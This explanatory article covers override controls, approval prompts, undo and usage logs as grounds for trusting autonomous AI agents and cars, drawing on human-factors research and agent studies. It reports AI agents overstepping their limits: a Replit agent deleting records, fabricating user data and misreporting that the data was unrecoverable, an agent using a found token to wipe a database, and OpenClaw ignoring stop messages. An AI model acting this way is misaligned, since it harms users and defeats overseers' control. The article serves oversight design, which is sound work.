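# User override and usage logs as grounds for trust in autonomous AI systems

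## What override controls and usage logs are, and how they bear on trust

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Software agents that answer email, cars that steer themselves on motorways, pumps that adjust a patient's dose and programs that sort benefit claims are all autonomous to some degree. Their builders and sellers usually offer assurances that a person can step in and that the system keeps a record of what it did. An *override* is any act by which a person blocks, stops, replaces or reverses what the system does or recommends. A *usage log* is a stored record of what the system and its users did, with times.

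For example, an agent might handle one woman's email and purchases. Her daughter's school writes that the girl needs waterproof boots for a trip on Friday. The agent opens the message, searches three shops, puts a pair of boots in a basket, shows the woman the price and asks for her approval. She taps "approve". The agent pays, then replies to the school that the boots are on their way.

The user could have rejected the purchase, pressed stop while the agent was still searching, or finished the checkout herself. She can still send the boots back. The software logged the time it opened the message, its search terms, the pages it loaded, the request for approval, her tap four seconds later, the order number and the text of the reply. It did not log whether she read the request before she tapped, because it had no way to detect that.

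### Forms of override

Overrides differ mainly in when they take effect. An *approval prompt* is a request that a person accept or reject one proposed action before the system carries it out. Rejecting the action at this stage leaves nothing to undo. But the person is judging a description of the action, so if a prompt to buy boots gives the price but not the size, they may carefully approve the wrong pair. People also become less attentive as they answer more prompts, which is called *approval fatigue*.

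While an autonomous system is acting, a person can interrupt it, which halts the system, or take over and perform the task in its place. Interruption is enough when stopping is safe, as when a system is partway through filling a shopping basket. A car in the fast lane can't safely stop, so its driver has to take over. That requires skill and an awareness of the surrounding traffic, and the driver has had little reason to maintain either while the system was driving.

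Reversal happens after the system has acted, and how much it can repair depends on the action. A user can return boots the system bought, but if it has sent a reply to a school, the most the user can do is send a correction. When an official restores a benefit that a program wrongly stopped, the claimant may already have gone weeks without the money. Reversal also depends heavily on the log, because people can't undo an action they don't know about.

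### Logs, traces and audit records

The full log of the boot purchase might run to hundreds of lines, most of them meaningless to the woman who wanted the boots. Its usual readers are the developer, who built the agent and looks for faults, and the deployer, who put the agent into service and has to keep it running. The woman sees a *trace*, the part of the record that the software shows a user to explain the steps the agent took. Her trace shows that the agent read the school's message, compared three shops and ordered boots. An *audit record* is a log entry kept so that someone other than its maker can verify what happened. A bank settling a disputed payment, a regulator or a court might need one.

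One entry can serve all of these readers, but they need different things from it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS for assessing AI applications, treats transparency for users and affected people, transparency for experts, and auditability as separate risk areas, each with its own criteria. The separation makes sense because the person whose money the agent spent may find a complete log useless, and a trace that is easier to read may leave out the failed payment that an investigator would want to see.

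### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Designers often treat override controls and usage logs as a source of trust. In *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, a survey of household agents, Chandra and Navneet (2025) hold that systems that act on their own initiative need transparency, consent and override to maintain trust and accountability. They present this as a design principle, not a tested finding. If it is true, whether that is a good thing depends on what "trust" means.

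Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a widely used review of the psychology, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, or letting the system act, whether or not one trusts it. The two often go together, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, and a hurried user may let a machine she distrusts go ahead because she would otherwise have to do the work herself.

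*Warranted trust* is trust that matches how well the system performs the task in hand. Suppose the woman tries two agents that each take 200 actions a month. One is right 95% of the time and makes 10 mistakes, while the other is right 60% of the time and makes 80. She expects each to be right about 80% of the time, which would mean 40 mistakes. She therefore trusts the better agent too little, and wastes effort checking orders that were fine, and trusts the worse agent too much, expecting only half the mistakes it will make. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability *calibration*. They would say her trust has poor *resolution*, because a large difference in capability produces little or no difference in trust. Trust also has to match capability on each task, since an agent may be excellent at reordering groceries and poor at answering a solicitor.

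If both agents get an undo button, she will probably feel more comfortable with each of them, but the worse agent will still make 80 mistakes. The button helps only with mistakes she notices while they can still be reversed. If she checks one action in ten at random and spots every error in those she checks, she will catch about 8 of the 80. That improvement is too small to justify how much her trust has increased.

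Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta for remarks that linked the car's driving to feelings of safety or trust. Among remarks about unwanted braking, 21 described feeling unsafe and 7 described feeling safe. Two of the drivers who felt safe explained that they could take over quickly, and one of them almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to do so. That readiness may well have made them safer, but it didn't improve the car's braking, and an interview can't establish whether they would have reacted in time. The interviewees were volunteers from a test programme, recruited through social media, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary drivers.

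Asking people how much they trust a system does not reveal how they will use it. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to adjust users' trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported without a matching change in what they did. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should aim at appropriate behaviour, which they can observe, rather than at the feeling of trust. In one condition of an older experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected more of its failures than people who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%).

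### Why supervising automation is hard

Both assurances depend on a person who is paying attention and knows what to do. Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, gave reasons to doubt that assumption long before software agents existed. In the classic statement of this doubt, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants and flight decks where a computer ran the process and an operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong.

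Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Taking over also fails, because manual skill fades without practice, and an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. She will also lack a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but there is no time for that in an emergency. An emergency probably calls for unusual actions, so an operator whose skills have faded will need more skill than average.

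The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, and then asked the operator to check its decisions. She can't repeat the calculation in real time, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why hers should prevail. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. She also doubted that keeping records would help. Managers had tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

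Her paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to the woman with the boots. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas an agent that raises a prompt every few minutes creates a different problem. The woman can also leave a purchase on hold overnight, which a pilot cannot do with an aircraft. The paper's point about checking a system that works faster than its supervisor still largely applies.

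In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley used *misuse* to mean relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and *disuse* to mean neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected their automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

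Misuse is close to what later writers call *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes bystanders who never chose to rely on the machine among the victims, in cases ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

Disuse often starts with false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley blame on designers who ignore how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the agent's warning catches 99% of frauds but also flags 1% of honest purchases. In 1,000 purchases, it will produce about one true warning and ten false ones. A user who learns to dismiss the warnings is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will probably dismiss the true one too. Parasuraman and Riley use *abuse* to mean automation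 that designers and managers introduce without regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the person to do whatever the machine doesn't. A "human in the loop" whose only job is to approve things can easily be an example.

Lee and See think better information can help with these problems, and they distinguish information about how well a system has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it for. They also warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because people have to be able to take it in. A usage log may therefore contain everything a user needs and still not change her trust.

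### Meaningful human control

Real control may require more than being present and able to press a button. The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and intended it to cover cars and other civilian systems too. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because the toss is part of her own decision. They treat an autonomous system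 as part of such a process, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to suit. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have misclassified a husky in snow. Similarly, an agent that always buys the cheapest item will have a log with no mistakes if its user has always wanted the cheapest item, but it will fail her the first time that delivery by Friday matters more. Her past purchases can't reveal this flaw if price and delivery time never conflicted.

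"Tracking" in this sense differs from usage tracking, the collection of data about what users do. A company can record every click and still sell a system that does not respond to its users' reasons.

The second condition is *tracing*. It must be possible to trace the system's conduct back to at least one person, among those who design, deploy or use it, who is able to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. This, too, is different from showing someone a trace. Suppose the developers know that the agent often gets shoe sizes wrong but assume that users check every order, while the woman accepts that the orders are hers but believes the agent is reliable about sizes. The log can identify all of them, but none of them meets the condition. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and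 van den Hoven insist that tracing helps prevent harm as well as assign blame afterwards, because a person who understands both the system and their own accountability can act to prevent the harm.

The account is stricter than a rule that a human must approve each action, because a reflexive tap on a prompt doesn't satisfy it. It is more permissive in that no one has to be close to the action in time or space. Some critics of autonomous weapons demand a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control could in principle come earlier, from how people design a system and where they deploy it, though they doubt that present military training and procedures are enough. They also say that control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it.

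The theory does not specify whose reasons count in a given case or how much responsiveness is enough. Suryana and colleagues resolved this for their study by asking only whether the car did what its driver expected, which is measurable but leaves out other road users, such as a cyclist in the next lane. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, aimed to clear up an ambiguity in the discussion so that designers could apply the idea more easily.

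Whether a stop button and a log justify trusting a particular system depends on three questions. Can a person notice a problem, decide what to do and act in time? Can someone who reads the log understand what happened and find the error? Who is accountable for the outcome?

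## Designing an override that works when it is needed

An override works only if a person notices the problem, can reach the control and has the authority to use it, and the control takes effect in time. A stop button on an infusion pump won't help the patient if the nurse is in another room. A benefits officer may spot a wrongly stopped payment within the hour, but that won't help the claimant if only a head-office team can restart it.

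People often fail to notice a problem because each of the agent's steps looks plausible. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that an agent can take a long series of such steps, none of which triggers a stop, and still produce a result its user never agreed to. Huang retells the case of an entrepreneur whose Replit coding agent, on their ninth day of working together, deleted 1,206 executive records, made up 4,000 user records and wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. A person who has to ask the agent what happened, or whether it can be undone, is relying on the system they are trying to override.

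The designer must first decide which actions people can override. An agent that only reads and summarises needs little more than an off switch. One that sends messages, makes payments or deletes data needs a control that covers every route to those actions, including routes that only software uses. The designer must then decide who may use the control. It usually makes sense to let more people stop a system than restart it, since the owner of an email agent, for example, loses only a few minutes to a mistaken stop. But a mistaken stop of an infusion pump could injure the patient, so a hospital has to restrict that right to trained staff and make sure one of them is always close by. The designer must also choose the form of the control, how fast it acts, and what state it leaves the system in.

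### What delay costs

While a person is reacting, the system keeps acting. If it works at a steady rate, the damage is easy to estimate:

items affected = rate of action × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong emails at 5 a second. Its owner notices after 30 seconds, needs 10 seconds to find the control, and the software takes 2 seconds to halt. The agent deletes 5 × 42 = 210 messages. An instant halt would save 10 of them, while an alert that cut the time to notice from 30 seconds to 10 would save 100. In this example, the designer should improve the alert before trying to make the halt faster.

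Rearranging the formula gives a rate limit. If the owner can accept losing 20 messages and the total delay is 42 seconds, the agent may delete at most 20 ÷ 42 messages per second, or about one every two seconds. At that rate, a legitimate clear-out of 3,000 messages takes an hour and three quarters instead of ten minutes. The limit also depends on the owner paying attention. If she is in a meeting for an hour, the slower agent can still delete about 1,700 messages before she looks at her phone.

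With staged deletion, the owner doesn't have to react quickly. The agent deletes 20 messages and can't continue until she confirms that they were the right ones, so she risks only those 20 however long she takes to look. But clearing 3,000 messages this way requires 150 confirmations, and she will probably stop reading the requests well before the last one.

Undo avoids both problems by keeping deleted messages recoverable for a time. If the owner reacts within this recovery period, she loses nothing. If she reacts later, the permanent loss is the deletion rate multiplied by how far the total delay exceeds the period. A 48-hour period easily covers both the 42-second delay and the meeting, but it is much weaker against slow mistakes. If an agent wrongly deletes three messages a day and the owner finds out after 14 days, 36 of the 42 messages are permanently lost. No sensible rate limit would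 have caught this either, though a daily summary of deletions might have.

The formula also assumes that each action affects one item. In 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the hosting provider, Railway. A limit of one action a minute would have made no difference, and hardly anyone could have noticed and reached a control in time.

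Railway's customers already had 48 hours to reverse a deletion, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog, but Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) acknowledges that this covered only deletions made in its dashboard, the web page that people click on. Deletions through its API, the interface that other programs call, took effect immediately. The agent had found a long-lived access token for the whole account on a developer's machine and used it to call the API. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the API. It also recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, but Crane couldn't have counted on that. The case suggests that designers should check that undo works through the interface the agent will use, and keep backups where the same command can't delete them.

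### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to help with her email. She ran it on a Mac mini at home and instructed it through a chat app. The best account of what followed is her own, in posts and a screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog.

Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation because the model can only take in a limited amount of text. By her account, the compaction dropped her instruction. The agent then began running commands to trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep.

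The screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. In a message that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she says she ran to the computer and the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on it. The diagnosis of the cause is her own and partly uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed one.

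Yue noticed the problem quickly and had full authority over her inbox. But she could reach only the chat window, not the computer, and what she typed there had no effect. She spent at least three minutes trying to stop the agent. At the rate in the earlier example, an agent would delete 900 messages in that time, though the screenshot doesn't show the real total.

A change to OpenClaw's code shortly afterwards offers a likely explanation. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the software had aborted a run only if the whole message matched the "/stop" command or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt). None of Yue's messages did. If her copy used that list, which nobody seems to have confirmed, "stop" alone would have worked where "STOP OPENCLAW" failed.

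The developers added phrases including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", both word for word from her messages. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) records that the new version also accepts trailing punctuation and stop words in other languages. The developers' own tests confirmed that "do not do that" still didn't count as a stop command at that point. OpenClaw's help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, does list the phrase.

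A longer list of stop phrases is better, but it can't include everything a frightened person might type. By default, the software passes any message it doesn't recognise to the model, which takes it into account at its next step. Users can change a setting so that every new message interrupts the run, but then harmless remarks interrupt it too. OpenClaw's web interface also has a stop button, which avoids the problem of wording. A person with only a phone needs an equally simple control on it.

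### Instructions and enforced stops

Yue's original instruction and her later messages were all text for a model to read. A model generates its next step from all the text in its context, so an instruction is one influence among many. The model may misread it or give it too little weight, and compaction may remove it entirely. An enforced stop is code outside the model that ends the process, withdraws the agent's access or refuses to carry out its commands, so it works regardless of what the model has read or written.

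*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) draws the same lesson from the case and describes one way to enforce a limit. Agents act by calling tools, which are operations such as "delete email" that other software provides. Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It checks each call against the user's rules, then forwards it, blocks it or holds it until the user decides. If several rules apply, the proxy follows the strictest. It sorts tools by their names and descriptions and doesn't examine the details of each call, so if the same tool could delete one draft or a whole mailbox, the proxy would treat both calls alike.

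In a report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use *interruptibility* to mean an operator's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent safely at any point, through mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. They advise developers to build those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. They cite a case study of OpenClaw in which Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running kill switches on a separate layer of the system. Huawei applies the idea to phones by forbidding agents to disable the "back" key or the function that closes a program.

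OpenClaw has an enforced control of this kind for commands. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that the computer running the commands checks whether each one needs a person's approval. If one does and the approval screen is unavailable, the computer refuses it by default. If Yue's instruction "don't act until I tell you to" had been such a setting, compaction could not have erased it. But the settings are in a file on that same computer, so they protect the user only if the agent can't edit it.

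An enforced stop can also fail to end work that the agent has already handed off. OpenClaw's "/stop" command clears queued requests and halts any sub-agents that the run has started. But according to its help page, users should end background processes by asking the agent to run a command. Stopping those processes therefore depends on the model carrying out a request, which is the same arrangement that failed for Yue.

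### Pausing, editing and handing back control

Stopping everything is a crude way to correct a small mistake, and many agent products offer finer controls. The table draws on OpenClaw's own documents, Yan's account of the permission rules in two coding agents, and Bengio and colleagues' summary of what the other makers have published.

| Product | Control | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent | Confirmation | Accept or refuse an action with real-world consequences |
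| | Watch mode | Supervise actively while the agent is on a sensitive site, such as email |
| Amazon's Bedrock Agents | User confirmation | Accept or refuse a proposed action |
| | Return of control | Change the details of an action or add information before it runs |
| LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | Approve, edit or reject | Decide on individual tool calls under a policy the builder sets |
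| Anthropic's Claude Code | Redirection | Change the agent's approach without abandoning the task |
| | Allow, ask and deny rules | Decide in advance which tools, commands, files and sites it may use |
| OpenAI's Codex | Approval modes, fixed policies and a sandbox | Set limits in advance, some of which the operating system enforces |
| OpenClaw | Stop phrases, "/stop" and a stop button | End the current run |
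| | Command approvals | Accept or refuse a command before the computer runs it |

Editing lets a person correct part of an action without rejecting all of it. If an agent is about to order the right boots in the wrong size, a person who can edit the order only has to change the size, while someone who can only accept or refuse has to reject the order, explain the mistake and check the next attempt. Return of control also lets the person supply information the agent never had, such as a delivery address.

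*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use this kind of freedom. Twenty people each completed 20 web tasks alongside an agent they could pause, override and resume. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The resulting 400 recordings contain 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. By these totals, people took 35% of the steps, but the paper's averages per task imply about 16%, so it is unclear how much of the work people did themselves.

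Participants gave three kinds of reason for stepping in. The first was error, such as when the agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. The second was preference. Some participants asked the agent to buy toothpaste and realised they cared about the brand only after seeing what it was choosing. The third was help with pages the agent couldn't handle, such as those with complicated menus or captchas. Guo and colleagues also included in this third group people who took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo.

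The second reason is a problem for designers who want users to state all their wishes at the start, because a person can't write down a preference that she discovers only by watching the agent work. She needs to see its choices while they are still easy to change, and she needs a way to correct one choice without starting again.

Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late they did so and whether they returned control:

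- *Takeover* users intervened rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- *Hands-on* users intervened often, also fairly late, and alternated with the agent.
- *Hands-off* users hardly intervened at all.
- *Collaborative* users made short, early corrections and consistently handed the task back.

The researchers set the number of groups at four and had only 20 participants, so the boundaries between groups are tentative. More than half of the tasks participants chose were information searches, and people may well behave differently when money is at stake. The patterns still have practical uses. A takeover user needs to find the task in a state she can continue from, while a collaborative user needs the agent to notice what she changed and carry on. A stop button alone offers little protection to a hands-off user, who depends on rate limits, undo and safe defaults.

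The researchers also trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask for help at the right moment. They report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the untrained models. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, but people intervened on only about one step in seven, so a rule that always predicts "no intervention" also scores 85.3%. The best model scored 0.302 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many real interventions a model predicts with how many of its predictions are correct.

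When 16 people used an agent with such a model built in, their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those for the earlier version. Twelve of them had never used the earlier version, and the ratings measured satisfaction, not mistakes caught. Predictions this weak may help an agent decide when to ask the user, but the user should still be able to interrupt the agent at any time.

### Taking over a moving car

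When an automated driving system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a *takeover request*, a signal for the driver to resume control. The delay formula applies here too, with distance in place of messages. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of a simulated car at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. At that speed, a car travels roughly 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26 seconds.

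The spread of response times matters more to a designer than the average. A warning long enough for the typical driver will be too short for the slowest drivers, who may have been the most absorbed in something else. People tend to respond faster when a request is urgent, but a hand on the wheel doesn't prove that the driver has built up the understanding of the current situation that Bainbridge's operators needed.

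Drivers can also be wrong about whether they are in control because of *mode confusion*, a mistaken belief about which functions are active. A driver who nudges the steering wheel might switch off automatic steering but leave automatic speed control on, and then assume both are off or both are on. The grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty* involved this kind of mistake. Its navigation system had lost its satellite signal and switched to estimating position from speed and heading, but the crew believed it was still using satellites.

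Yue's situation was similar. She thought the agent was in suggestion-only mode, and nothing on her screen showed that the mode had changed. A display of the current mode should therefore take its information from the code that enforces the mode. If it relies on the agent's own description, it can be wrong exactly when the user needs it.

Some drivers won't respond to a takeover request, because they are asleep or ill. The car then has to perform a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which brings it to the safest state it can reach without help, usually by slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. Under UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping, the car begins this manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure. The slowest participants in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed longer than that to take control. The manoeuvre reduces the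 danger but doesn't remove it, because stopping in a live lane is also risky.

Newer rules also cover cars in which nobody is expected to take over. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The framework includes vehicles that can operate without a *fallback user*, a person who stands ready to drive, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT. In such a car nobody is there to respond to a takeover request, so the vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself.

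### Safe states for other systems

Every autonomous system needs an equivalent of the minimal-risk manoeuvre for when it requests human help and nobody responds. For a software agent, the best default is usually to do nothing. OpenClaw, for example, refuses a command if the approval screen is unavailable. But doing nothing isn't always safe. A pump that stops delivering a drug because a nurse missed a prompt could harm the patient more than one that continues at the last approved dose. If a program flags a benefit claim and no official responds, delaying the decision would probably harm the claimant less than stopping the payment.

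Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished. If an agent is moving a meeting and its owner stops it after it has cancelled the old room but before it has booked the new one, she has no room. If the agent books the new room first, an interruption leaves her with two rooms, which is easier to fix. Bengio and colleagues describe a more general remedy from Google Cloud, an "undo stack" that bundles an agent's actions into groups that a person can reverse as a unit. They also describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by slowing the agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch in critical cases. The gentler steps give a person time to find out what is happening before deciding whether to abandon the work.

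None of this can fully undo a sent message, a leak of private information or a payment to a fraudster who has withdrawn the money. For actions like these, a person has to be able to intervene before the agent acts.

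## Deciding when the system must ask for approval

The simplest way to let a person intervene before an agent acts is to have the agent ask about everything. But an agent that handles someone's email, files and purchases might take 200 actions in a day, almost all of them harmless, and few people would read all 200 requests with care. Designers have four main ways to arrange approval:

- *Approval of every action.* The agent stops before each action and waits for a yes or no.
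- *Approval of a plan.* The agent sets out what it intends to do and, once the person agrees, carries out the steps without asking again.
- *Standing rules.* The user decides in advance which kinds of action the agent may take, must ask about or may never take.
- *Automated review.* A separate check, often by another AI model, lets most actions through and blocks the others or refers them to a person.

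Products often combine these. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. An agent needn't ask before archiving a newsletter, which is easy to reverse and matters little, but it should ask before paying a deposit to a new landlord, because that is hard to reverse and could be costly.

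Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could remove most prompts. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions would need to request approval for one or two of them. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each action in isolation, without information about the rest of the customer's system.

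### Approving every action

The main objection to asking for approval of everything is approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran.

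Of 1,053 testers who were each shown a dangerous command, only 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands in six. Some may not have understood the command. The testers were also working in someone else's test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm. A developer whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, because people who approve quickly get through more prompts.

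Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. A check could reach 89% by blocking almost everything, and the company doesn't report how many harmless commands this one blocked in the study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday work.

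In this study, testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This evidence avoids the artificial setting, but it is weaker in other ways. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

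### Approving a plan

In ordinary use, according to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate can be consistent with careful review: if one prompt in 100 concerned a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't prove that they are good at finding dangers in them, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done another way. A plan arrives before the work begins and describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which the user can usually judge better than a line of code.

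This arrangement is weak because the agent may not do what the plan describes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on how overseeing agents wears people down, cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A user who approves a plan to "tidy the project folder" may expect the agent to rename a few files when it is about to delete half the folder's contents.

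Approval of a plan therefore needs to come with limits that still apply while the agent works, preferably enforced outside the model. Further checkpoints during the task can also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress during a task rather than only at the end.

### Letting a program review the actions

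Automated review spares people most approval prompts. According to Anthropic, auto mode first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually inspect and undo. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a model used only to decide whether to allow an action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

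The classifier has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the slower second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. If the second stage also blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. Auto mode mostly blocks risky actions itself, whereas other designs refer them to the user.

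The classifier sometimes misjudges actions that are dangerous but might be what the user wants. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite work that other people rely on.

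A person could settle that question in a second if the agent asked her and she read what it asked. But an experiment by Yan found that people often say yes to things they never requested.

### Writing the rules in advance

Yan recruited people who did not work in the software industry and had each supervise the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant bought a $25 lounge pass and read the user's private messages.

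The 113 participants in the final analysis each used one of three designs. The first asked about every action. In the second, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand and referred ten of them to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

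| | Asked about every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Perhaps surprisingly, rules that users wrote calmly in advance protected them less well than decisions made in the middle of a task. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

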